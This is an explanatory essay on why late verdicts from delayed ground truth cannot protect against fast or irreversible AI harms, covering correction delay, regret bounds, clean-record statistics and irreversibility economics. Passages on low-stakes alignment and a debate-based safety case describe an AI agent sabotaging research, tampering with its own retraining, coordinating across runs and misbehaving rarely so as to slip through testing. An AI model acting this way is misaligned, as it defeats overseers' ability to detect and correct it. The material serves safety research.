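# The limits of delayed verification when AI harms are fast or irreversible

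## What a late verdict can and cannot do

AI systems now do some tasks that no person can evaluate at the time. A language model may estimate the chance that a court will rule a certain way next month, or pick a drug for a patient whose case baffles the doctors. People can check these answers only later, once the court rules or they see whether the patient recovers. Delayed verification means judging a system by such later events. It relies on delayed ground truth, which is evidence from events after a decision has taken effect that shows whether the decision was right. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) uses the term for RouteCast, a method that ranks competing strategic plans before anyone can know the right ranking and leaves the grading for later. A verdict is the finding, based on such evidence, that a particular decision was right or wrong.

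The worry that a verdict can be correct but useless predates current AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may understand what a machine did only long after it has finished, so their criticism comes too late to matter. A driver can likewise see a wall and react, but too late to avoid hitting it.

The harm done before a late verdict arrives depends on whether anyone acts on the system's decisions in the meantime. One system might publish forecasts that nobody acts on, while another chooses treatments that patients receive the same afternoon. If both are wrong equally often and the truth takes months to emerge in each case, the two sets of verdicts are equally good as evidence. But the forecaster's errors will have harmed no one by then, while the other system's patients will have lived with its errors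 for months.

### Why supervisors want late evidence

A supervisor who is less capable than the system has few alternatives to a late verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do safety research, states that human approval does not indicate correctness on vague tasks that are hard to supervise. A second model can act as judge, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that it re-reads the same information as the first and can pass on its own biases. A later event adds information that the system did not have when it answered, and it does not require an annotator.

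Turtel and colleagues built a training method that uses late verdicts. They gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and company news, along with articles published before a cutoff date. A separate model with access to later news determined the outcomes. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster had given to the actual outcome, so it lost 2.3 points for a 90% forecast that turned out wrong and 0.9 for a 60% one. They tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error halved. A model of the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

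The gain is large, but the baseline was weak, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. On 500 questions that the team generated, the score improved less, from 0.243 to 0.198. The team works for Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the training data, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, it is credible that a model can learn from events something that no judge could have taught it at the time.

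### Grading, correction and repair

Operators can use a verdict in three ways. They can grade the system, which only adds a result to its record. They can correct its future decisions by retraining, restricting or stopping it. Or they can repair the past decision by undoing its effects or compensating whoever suffered them.

Grading a system's decisions does not by itself protect anyone. A hospital might keep perfect records and establish after a year that its system chose the wrong drug for 7% of patients, but that finding would not make those patients any less ill. If the hospital then left the system running, the finding would not help next year's patients either. This difference between verification and protection does not show with the idle forecaster, because a grade is all that anyone wants from it. The experiment by Turtel and colleagues is a similar case, since nobody stood to lose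 anything while the answers were outstanding. Its questions resolved within days or weeks, all of them before training began, and it tested no feedback from a deployed system.

The one real exception is that a late verdict may protect people without leading to any correction, if somebody fears it beforehand. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which often comes afterwards and detects failures, remedies them or draws lessons from them. They give three reasons to review failures that nobody prevented: the firm can avoid a repeat, other firms can take warning, and managers who expect a review take more care beforehand. The first two are forms of correction, but the third takes effect before the decision is made. It is doubtful how much protection this extra care provides,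 since firms that fear a bad grade also have a reason not to look for one, as Manheim and Homewood note.

Repair requires more than correction. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transaction if it catches the fraud in time. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents by whether anyone can undo them, and it sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state, because restoring a backup does not make people forget what they saw. A medical treatment fails the first condition, because no hospital has a full record of the patient's state beforehand.

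The remaining option is compensation, which makes up for a harm with an acceptable equivalent instead of restoring the earlier state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi allow it where a bounded difference remains and "the principal", the actor whose powers of recovery are in question, accepts that difference. This is sensible when an agent leaves a stray internal table in a database, but it gives the decision to the wrong person when the harm falls on a third party. A patient should decide whether money makes up for a ruined liver, and the hospital's view should count for little.

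Harm is irreversible when nobody can restore either the earlier state or an acceptable equivalent. It need not be large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* distinguishes endurable from terminal harms at every scale, from one person to all of humanity. Death and permanent severe brain injury are terminal for one person. A conventional world war would be horrible but counts as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover.

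### The correction delay

For correction, the quantity that matters is the time from a decision to the moment its verdict changes what the system does. This is the correction delay, and it has three parts:

*correction delay = signal + recognition + response*

The correction delay has three parts. The signal is the wait for evidence to arrive. Recognition is the time people need to work out from the evidence that a decision was wrong. Response is the time they need to retrain, restrict or stop the system. Suppose a hospital's AI system chooses the wrong drug, and the resulting liver damage shows after 90 days. The hospital's statisticians take 30 days to distinguish the damage from the effects of the disease and trace it to the system, and the administration takes 10 days to switch the system off. The correction delay is 130 days, and a better off switch could shorten it by at most 10.

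Each part can fail on its own, and Wiener illustrated most of these failures. He compared a missing signal to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of his automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The sorcerer's apprentice easily notices the flood, but if he had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before finding it.

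Recognition is perhaps the easiest part to overlook. Evidence can still mislead after it arrives. Manheim and Homewood cite predictive policing, where feedback can mask errors. Officers go where the program sends them and record crime there, and the records then seem to confirm its predictions. In such a case, more data may prolong the delay.

David Collingridge, who wrote on the social control of technology around 1980, called decisions that avoid these problems corrigible. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes his definition, under which a decision is corrigible if people can discover quickly and at little expense that it was wrong, and if the error does only minor damage that they can remove quickly and at little expense. A short correction delay is therefore not enough, because the damage must also be small and removable. A decision to give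 a fatal dose is not corrigible, even if the laboratory reports the dose within the hour.

### What builds up in the meantime

Exposure is the number of decisions that have taken effect while their verdicts are still pending. At 20 patients a day, the hospital treats 2,400 people in the 120 days before the first verdict, and another 200 in the 10 days it then takes to stop the system. A forecaster that answers 20 questions a day with the same delay has the same exposure, but its errors cause no loss if nobody acts on the forecasts. The two systems differ in their stakes per decision, the largest loss that one decision can cause, which for the treatment is a patient's life. When the stakes per decision are small enough, a supervisor can tolerate a lot of exposure and keep retraining the system as verdicts come in.

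How high the stakes are depends on what counts as one decision. If the system writes a treatment protocol and forty hospitals adopt it, that is a single decision, and its stakes include every patient in those hospitals. Advice that looks low-stakes because each patient is one case among thousands may be high-stakes when it sets the protocol for all of them.

In the example so far, the harm to each patient stays with that patient. Compounding harm grows in proportion to its current size until somebody stops it. Suppose the system's choice of antibiotics breeds a resistant infection and cases double every 10 days. Over a correction delay of 130 days, they double 13 times, and one case becomes 8,192. Shortening the delay by 10 days would halve that number, so the administrators' slowness matters more here than in the earlier example.

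Compounding harm may also pass its containment limit, the size beyond which people can no longer stop it with the means at hand. After that, even a prompt response to the verdict can't stop the harm. For example, shutting down the system that prescribed the antibiotics does not stop the infection.

### The argument against relying on late verdicts

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A verdict can change only later decisions, unless someone can repair the harm already done.
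2. Some harms allow no repair.
3. Some harms grow past the containment limit within the correction delay.
4. Some deployments reach full scale within the correction delay.
5. Therefore late verdicts, however accurate, cannot protect people from such harms, and any protection must act before the decision takes effect or the harm spreads.

A verdict changes only later decisions, almost by definition. The claims about repair, growth and scale all begin with "some", and each needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply the same standard to catastrophe arguments in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they argue that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

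A verdict on a fatal prescription comes too late for the patient who died, but it can still do a great deal to protect later patients. Late evidence protects nobody only when one decision did all the damage, the harm can no longer be controlled, or everyone has already taken the drug.

Bostrom argued that the approach of "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" is unworkable for existential disasters, because they leave no opportunity to learn. Wiener had made much the same point about machines that learn to fight a nuclear war. He wrote that they could not be trained on real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before they had enough experience.

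The claim about scale also has a precedent in what Collingridge called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but do not know enough about its harms; by the time they do, changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling complained in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that many people cite the dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge considered monitoring for errors insufficient, so he also recommended keeping other options open and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error. People must do both before any verdict arrives.

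Nagaraj and Lee (2026) formalize this argument in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper. Both are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in their own names. They define the expected harm from an AI agent as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. Expected harm can be reduced by review, which catches harmful actions, by reversibility, which undoes their effects, and by prevention, which removes the agent's ability to take them. They prove that when harm is irreversible, only prevention can bring the worst outcomes within an acceptable limit, and no amount of review or reversibility is enough.

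The proof rests on the axiom that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which already contains a good part of the conclusion. Someone who believes in human approval before each action should reject this axiom. But it is trivially true for late verdicts, because they come after the action.

A later chapter of the same work is more open to dispute. There the probability of an eventual catastrophe depends only on the rate at which irreversible events arise, whatever the operators do while the system runs. This follows from an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, in effect that intervention at runtime does not change that rate. Defenders of late verdicts should challenge this assumption. If small errors and catastrophic errors have common causes, verdicts on the small ones may arrive first, and operators who retrain the system in response may make the catastrophe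 less likely. Near-miss reporting depends on this possibility. It fails when the catastrophic error is the first of its kind, or when a system does well on small tasks but badly on the one that matters. That is why *Automated alignment is harder than you think* calls for agents that perform reliably on such tasks the first time.

Croy objects to Collingridge that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be. People also need some foresight to tell which decisions require protection before the verdict arrives. Croy thinks people are seldom wholly ignorant of the future. The makers of the automobile in 1908 could not foresee its effects on the air, but by 1990 people could forecast the consequences of an electric car far better. Any test that sorts tasks by whether late verdicts can cover them relies on this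 kind of partial foresight, which requires less knowledge than full verification. For example, a doctor who cannot tell whether the system has picked the right drug can often still tell whether a wrong one could kill the patient.

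## How much loss builds up before the verdict

Late verdicts work best when a system makes many decisions and no single one can do much harm. For example, when an assistant that approves refunds for an online shop makes a mistake, the shop loses about $50, finds the error when it checks its accounts, and can retrain the assistant long before such errors threaten the business. Researchers have calculated how much such a system can lose while verdicts are pending, and their results depend heavily on the assumption that each loss is small.

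### Low-stakes alignment

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this favourable case in his 2021 essay *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, then of Redwood Research, explains that an AI system's actions are difficult to judge, and that a capable system could also cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a handful of them. Christiano assumed away the second problem so that he could work on the first.

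In his formal version, a system receives T inputs one after another and gives an output for each. Christiano defines the value of an output as the expected utility if the system gives that output and then behaves as an aligned system would from then on. The bound ρ is the largest difference in this value that the choice of one output can make, so it corresponds to the stakes per decision. Because the value includes all later consequences, a decision that let the system tamper with its own retraining would make ρ enormous even if it caused no immediate harm.

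The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before the operator can retrain on the data from a given decision. Christiano's target is a total utility over T decisions within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where O means "up to a constant factor". Because of the square root, quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the permitted loss, so the average permitted loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

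The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, so meeting the target is useful only if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. If the shop's assistant approves 1,000 refunds before retraining, ρk is $50,000, which a large shop can survive. If one decision can destroy a city, the system could destroy many cities before retraining and still meet the target.

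To argue that the target is achievable, Christiano imagines a history in which an aligned system makes every decision, then swaps in the real system's decisions one at a time. Each swap changes the utility by at most ρ, and the changes add up to the regret, the gap between the real system and the aligned one. If the operator can measure each change, ordinary training can reduce it. The theorem behind this step holds only for convex losses, roughly those shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and neural networks do not have such losses. Christiano acknowledges this and argues, plausibly but without proof, that whatever keeps training from finding the best network would also hold back the aligned system. He works through only the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave similarly.

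Christiano made a bigger concession about measurement. He wrote that nobody can hope to compute the real differences in utility, because the best decision may depend on facts that yield no feedback for years. He therefore required the system only to do as well as the aligned one in subjective expectation. This is reasonable, but it gives up on delayed verification, because the training signal becomes somebody's estimate instead of an observed outcome. An operator who insists on observed outcomes must add the decisions made during the wait to k. At 1,000 decisions a day and five years to each outcome, k is about 1.8 million.

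*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses estimates rather than events. It outlines the argument a company would need to make before letting a slightly superhuman AI agent do research for it. Two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is true, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the results. This keeps k small, but the trained agent still gets a fraction ε′ of cases wrong, so the paper's version of the bound is O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

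The added term grows in proportion to T, so the loss it adds per decision does not shrink over time. If ε′ is 1%, the term is 10,000ρ after a million decisions and 1,000,000ρ after a hundred million. The other term grows only tenfold over the same range. An operator may have to choose between a judge who rules promptly but is sometimes wrong and an event that settles the matter years too late.

Buhl and colleagues also describe how to keep the stakes low. Their agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on questions that would take a person a week or two. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The company must estimate how many bad actions successful sabotage would need and show that the agent cannot make that many errors in one run. If the agent takes 5,000 actions and errs once in 1,000, it makes about five errors. It is then very unlikely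 to complete sabotage that needs fifty bad actions, but it could complete sabotage that needs only three. The calculation treats each error as the most harmful one possible, because nobody knows where the judge fails. Buhl and colleagues still expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not count as low-stakes.

### What delay costs a learner

Christiano's k√T was only a target, and learning theorists have proved tighter results on delay, some of them long before his essay. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári found that delay multiplies regret when an adversary chooses the cases to make the learner do as badly as possible, but only adds to regret when the cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

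The method for the adversarial case shows why delay multiplies regret. Suppose each verdict arrives 90 decisions late. The method runs 91 copies of an ordinary learner in rotation, so each copy has its verdict before its next turn but handles only one case in 91. Over a million decisions, each copy handles about 11,000 cases. If regret grows as the square root of the number of cases, each copy's regret is about 105. The total for all 91 copies is about 9,500, which is roughly √(kT).

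Weinberger and Ordentlich proved in 2002 that no method can do better than these copies against an adversary by more than a constant factor, even though it seems wasteful that the copies share nothing. The result holds at least when the learner finds out how every option would have done. The adversary can hold conditions fixed for 91 decisions and then change them, so each batch of verdicts describes conditions that have just ended.

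Under stable random conditions, a late verdict is still good evidence about the next case. The delay adds loss roughly once, when the learner makes k uninformed decisions at the start. After that, it learns almost as fast as it would have without delay. Shamir and Szlak (2017) state in *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* that the learner's regret over T decisions is on the order of √T + k.

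Both results count delay in decisions, so a system that makes many decisions a day has a long delay even if its verdicts take no longer than usual. At 1,000 decisions a day, a 90-day wait makes k 90,000. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) defines delay as the number of decisions the learner makes between one decision and its feedback. It proves that the sum of these delays equals the sum of the pending verdicts counted at each decision, so average delay equals average exposure.

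The table gives the regret in multiples of ρ, ignoring constants.

| Rate | k = 90, one million decisions | k = 90,000, ten years at 1,000 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| k√T (Christiano's target) | 90,000 | 172 million |
| √(kT) (adversary) | about 9,500 | about 573,000 |
| √T + k (stable random conditions) | 1,090 | about 91,900 |

The busy system makes 3.65 million decisions in ten years, so it can lose at most 3.65 million times ρ. Christiano's target permits 47 times that. At this pace, the target would not rule out any possible loss for about 22,000 years, until √T exceeds k. This is due more to his loose formula than to late verdicts, because a limit based on √(kT) falls below the maximum possible loss after 90 days. But even that limit allows the system to lose 16% of the maximum over ten years, compared with 2.5% under stable conditions.

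Real systems fall between the two cases. A disease that behaves the same way every year is close to the stable case, while fraud detection is closer to the adversarial one because fraudsters change their methods once the old ones stop working. Shamir and Szlak show that a learner can move towards the better rate by shuffling the order of its cases. With a delay of 90, shuffling a million cases in blocks of 8,100 would cut the regret from about 9,500 to about 1,400. But the blocks must be longer than the delay, so with the 90-day wait, some customers would wait more than 90 days for a decision, which defeats the purpose of a fast system.

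Operators also usually see only the outcome of what the system did. A hospital learns how a patient fared on the chosen drug, but not how he would have fared on the alternative. For this kind of feedback, Ryabchenko and colleagues give a bound on the loss with one term for delay and another for learning. With a million decisions, a delay of 90 and a single number to choose each time, the delay term is still about 9,500, but the learning term is about 31,600, so a faster verdict would help less than knowing what the other drug would have done.

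These theories tolerate delay because they cap the loss from each decision. Ryabchenko and colleagues get this cap by assuming that the set of possible decisions has a limited size and that the loss changes at a limited rate across it. In one of their refinements, the learner can write off decisions whose verdicts are slow. Suppose 100 verdicts out of a million each stay pending for 500,000 decisions, and the rest arrive at once. Waiting for all of them makes the delay term about 7,100. The learner does better to write off those 100 decisions, since the cap limits the added loss to 100ρ. This is sensible for refunds, but it would be reckless if the slowest verdicts belonged to the worst harms, as may happen with a drug that causes cancer after twenty years.

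In *Risk-Averse Learning with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a learner to minimize the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. Although they focus on rare, large losses, they still assume a maximum loss and a maximum delay, and that the operator knows the maximum delay before learning starts. Their error bound grows as the share of cases counted as worst shrinks. For the worst 1%, it guarantees an estimate of the average loss to within a tenth of the maximum loss only if the estimated probability of every level of loss is accurate to within 0.05 percentage points.

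Low regret also doesn't guarantee low harm, because Joulani and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If some patients die under every available strategy, patients can still die when the learner has no regret.

### Ten failures before the first verdict counts

Regret bounds allow for the worst case, so they do not show an operator how many failures to expect, but a simpler calculation does. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Each verdict arrives after 90 days, and the operator stops the system the day the first bad verdict arrives. Suppose also that the harm from each failure does not grow, unlike the harms in "Harm that grows or is already under way".

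The system fails once every ten days on average, so its first failure falls on average on day 10. The operator learns of it on day 100. By then about nine more failures have occurred, which makes ten. If luck postpones the first failure to day 40, the operator learns of it on day 130, and the expected total is still ten:

*expected failures = 1 + failures per day × correction delay = 1 + 0.1 × 90 = 10*

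The operator can shrink only the part that depends on the delay. Halving the delay would cut the total to 5.5, and an immediate verdict would cut it to 1.

If each failure is a wrong refund of $50, the shop loses $500 over 100,000 decisions. Stopping the assistant might well cost more than letting it run, so the shop could wait a year for verdicts without much harm.

If each failure kills a patient, ten people are dead by the time the hospital learns that anything is wrong. Over ten years at the same rate, the system would have killed 365 people, so stopping it on day 100 prevents about 97% of those deaths. Whether the hospital should stop it depends on how often doctors would make the same fatal error without it. If they make it once in 5,000 cases, the system is saving lives and the hospital should leave it on.

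If doctors make the error once in 20,000 cases, the system is twice as deadly as they are, but the hospital can't tell this from one death. Over 100,000 cases, it would expect about five deaths from the doctors and ten from the system. A system only as deadly as the doctors would cause ten or more deaths about 3% of the time, so the hospital needs roughly 100,000 verdicts to be fairly confident that the system is worse. The last of them arrives on day 190, when the system has caused about 19 deaths. Recognition alone has added 90 days to the correction delay.

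If each failure is a catastrophe that kills a million people, the first is expected on day 10. People would presumably notice it without waiting for the 90-day verdict, but even an immediate verdict would prevent only the other nine catastrophes. Learning theory needs different assumptions when a single error is final, and "Irreversible errors and the value of later information" discusses them.

The calculation is also optimistic because it treats failures as independent. A faulty update can make a system fail on every case of a certain kind. At worst, all 90,000 pending decisions are wrong, and the loss is the full ρk from Christiano's formula. In the refund example, the loss rises from $500 to $4.5 million.

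### What a clean record proves

Operators may want to wait until a system has a clean record before trusting it with more. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons about relying on clean records when many were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. Under their rule of three, if n operations have passed without a certain complication, we can be 95% confident that its risk is below about 3/n, provided n is greater than 30.

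The rule follows from the chance of n clean operations in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true risk is p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n. A surgeon with 300 clean operations can therefore rule out a risk above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a risk of 0.9%.

Pending decisions do not count towards n. On day 100, the system in the example has made 100,000 decisions, but only the first 10,000 have verdicts. A clean record would put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate, three times the true rate. The record has a 37% chance of being clean that day, although the system will have failed about nine times among the pending decisions.

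The limit 3/n is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in decision calculations to be conservative can backfire. A hospital that assigned a 1% risk of death to a new vaccine after 300 injections without a death might reject it and lose far more patients to the disease. The paper recommends using everything known about the risk, including prior knowledge. That is good advice for a vaccine that resembles older ones, but it helps less with a new kind of AI system, about which people may have little relevant prior knowledge.

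Self-driving cars show how long it takes to collect enough evidence about a rare harm. In 2016, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016).

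Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost exactly the distance RAND said was needed, but Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's crashes in Phoenix and elsewhere, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. If that death counts against the robotaxi, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

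Injuries are common enough that researchers can measure their rate much sooner than the death rate. Clubic also reports a study by the American insurers' research institute, which covered only 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. This is encouraging, and it suggests that the cars don't kill unusually many people, but this is inferred from injuries, and the miles driven do not prove it.

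Suppose people will accept a system only if it causes a disaster less than once in 100 million decisions. They need 300 million clean verdicts, which would take over 800 years at 1,000 decisions a day. A system that makes a million decisions a day would finish in 300 days, plus 90 for the last verdicts. But if its true rate were exactly one in 100 million, it would cause about three disasters during those 300 days. At any failure rate p, a trial of 3/p decisions produces three failures on average. People might accept three wrong refunds in such a test, but they would not accept three disasters.

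The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but low-stakes alignment relies on retraining the system whenever new verdicts arrive. After a large enough change, the old verdicts no longer describe the current system, and n starts again near zero. Frequent retraining therefore makes it harder to build up a long record for any one version of the system.

A rare failure may also be deliberate. Ziegler describes a misaligned system that cannot tell whether it is in training or in use, so it misbehaves at random and very rarely. If it does so once in 100,000 decisions, it has a 90% chance of getting through a test of 10,000 decisions without misbehaving. Over 10 million decisions in use, it would misbehave about 100 times.

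### Disaster in small steps

Disaster can still happen when the stakes of each decision are limited, as Christiano warned in the same essay. He imagined a world full of safeguards in which any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people did not understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still do enormous damage, because the situation could get worse in a thousand small steps.

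Such a disaster can happen without violating his formula, because the formula assumes that the operator can recognize each small loss. Buhl and colleagues add an error term for losses the operator fails to recognize. Suppose one decision can destroy at most one ten-thousandth of everything people value, and the system makes an unrecognized error of that size in 1% of decisions. After a million decisions, these errors would add up to the loss of everything people value.

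Late verdicts may miss a gradual decline even when every outcome is eventually known. Suppose a system repeatedly revises a hospital's dosing guidelines, raising a dose by 0.1% each time, and the hospital compares the patients treated under each revision with those treated just before it. No trial of a practical size could detect the effect of so small a change, so every revision passes. After 1,000 revisions, the dose is 2.7 times the original. The hospital would easily see the difference if it had kept some patients on the original guidelines, so it needs a fixed point of comparison more than faster verdicts.

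That remedy works only where people know what to measure. Research is harder, because a paper can mislead its readers without containing a false sentence. Buhl and colleagues admit that their debates might not catch errors that are harmful only in combination. Resetting the data centre after each run makes it harder for the agent to build on its earlier errors. But they note that separate runs might coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying system.

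## Irreversible errors and the value of later information

Information is useful only if it can still change a decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an irreversible project can lower its net benefits, in which case an efficient policy will generally restrict the project. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who learn how much people value the forests can use that knowledge to save them only if they have not yet built the road.

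### One verdict in three situations

Suppose a water company can let an AI system run its wells for two periods. The system pumps harder than the company's engineers would, which earns an extra $10 million a period. The harder pumping also has a 10% chance of drawing seawater into the aquifer and causing a loss of $150 million in the second period. A neighbouring company with the same kind of aquifer started earlier, so the first company will learn from the neighbour's wells by the end of the first period whether the pumping is harmful.

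If the company can avert the loss by stopping in time, it should start at once. It earns $10 million in the first period, then continues if the verdict is good and stops if it is bad. Since a good verdict has a 90% chance, this plan is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = $19 million on average. Without the verdict, the company's best plan would be to pump for one period and stop, earning $10 million, because a second period would earn another $10 million but lose $15 million on average.

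Now suppose that one period of pumping is enough to ruin the aquifer. If the company starts at once, it earns $10 million in each of the two periods and loses $15 million on average, for an expected gain of $5 million. A bad verdict after the first period doesn't help, because the seawater is already on its way in and stopping would only give up the second period's earnings. If the company waits, it earns nothing in the first period and pumps in the second only if the verdict is good, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = $9 million.

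| Plan ($ million) | With the verdict | Without it | Value of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, stopping averts the loss | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| Start now, loss is irreversible | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wait one period | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The verdict is equally accurate in all three rows and arrives on the same day, but it is worth nothing in the middle row because the company can no longer do anything to avert the loss. Better evidence would not change that. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that the same holds for any irreversible first step in a two-period model. The step has the same value for someone who expects to learn more, someone who does not, and someone who thinks it must be taken now or never.

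A company that replaced the uncertain loss with its average would compare $5 million with nothing and start pumping. Henry proved that planners who calculate this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Both 1974 results apply most clearly to yes-or-no projects. When planners can choose the size of a project, the case for holding back can fail, for instance if people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this case holds more widely than economists had generally recognized.

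Economists use the name "option value" for two different quantities in this example. The quasi-option value is what the verdict adds once the company has decided to wait, which is $9 million. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck defined for business investments is what the company gains from being allowed to wait at all, which is only $4 million because it could have had $5 million by pumping at once. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argues that the two are equal, but they differ here, and Traeger works out the exact relation between them. The $9 million is the relevant number for judging a late verdict.

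The risk of irreversible harm justifies waiting only if the harm is likely and severe enough. If the chance of seawater were below about 7%, or the loss below $110 million, the company would do better to start at once. To decide, the company needs a rough idea of how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, which is the partial foresight that Croy described.

### When waiting teaches nothing

The value of waiting in the example comes entirely from learning the results of the neighbour's wells. Fisher stresses that an option to postpone is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD, which advises governments on cost-benefit analysis, likewise lists the chance to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for waiting to have value.

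Delayed ground truth often fails this condition, because it comes from decisions that have taken effect. Without the neighbour, the company can find out about the seawater only by pumping. If it waits, it will know no more at the end of the first period than it does now. Waiting for evidence is worth nothing when the evidence exists only if somebody takes the risk, so the same calculation that supported waiting now supports pumping at once, for an expected $5 million.

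The company could try one well in a hundred. If each well can ruin only its own patch of the aquifer, the trial costs almost nothing and the plan is worth just under $9 million, nearly as much as learning from the neighbour. But if a single well can ruin the whole aquifer, the trial risks $150 million to earn $100,000, and the plan loses $4.9 million on average. Trials make late verdicts useful when a smaller trial does less harm. "Deployment that outruns its evidence" covers how fast an operator should expand after a trial.

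The neighbour also had to go first. Each company would prefer another to take that risk, but if they all wait, none learns anything.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example if the town has no other source of water. The company must then subtract the harm of waiting from the $9 million.

### Why the chances multiply

So far the loss has been a sum of money that earnings can offset, which is the wrong way to treat a harm that nothing can make up for later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) reworks the theory of learning from a stream of decisions for such harms. It defines catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a car crash as well as the destruction of a city.

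In this model, the payoff from a decision is the chance that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a long run is the product of all the payoffs. For example, if each payoff is 0.9, a learner's chance of getting through two decisions is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying the payoffs follows from the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the risks to be independent, because each payoff already assumes that nothing has gone wrong so far.

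Adding the payoffs from each decision would hide the danger, because many safe decisions would make up for a catastrophic one. Suppose the payoff from each decision is the chance that it avoids catastrophe. A steady learner with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each of 1,000 decisions would have a total payoff of 999. So would an erratic learner that is safe on 999 decisions and certain to cause a catastrophe on the other. But the steady learner has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 1,000 decisions, while the erratic learner has none.

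The usual goal of learning theory, an average regret that shrinks towards zero, is also too weak. Suppose each decision carries a 1/√T risk of catastrophe, where T is the number of decisions. Over 100 decisions, the risk per decision is 10%, and the learner has about 1 chance in 38,000 of surviving them all. Over 10,000 decisions, the risk per decision falls to 1%, but the chance of surviving them all also falls, to about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If the risk per decision is 1/T, the chance of survival stays near 37% as T grows. Survival approaches certainty only if the risk per decision shrinks faster than 1/T, so that the total risk approaches zero.

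Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's, and they require this difference to approach zero as T grows. Although the total risk cannot fall during a run, it is lower for a longer run than for a shorter one because the learner knows T in advance and sets its caution accordingly.

Their learner never observes a payoff. People can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, and a decision that went well may have been lucky. The learner's only source of information is the mentor, who shows what he would do with the current input when asked, so the learner never receives a verdict on its own decisions, early or late.

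### A learner that asks too rarely

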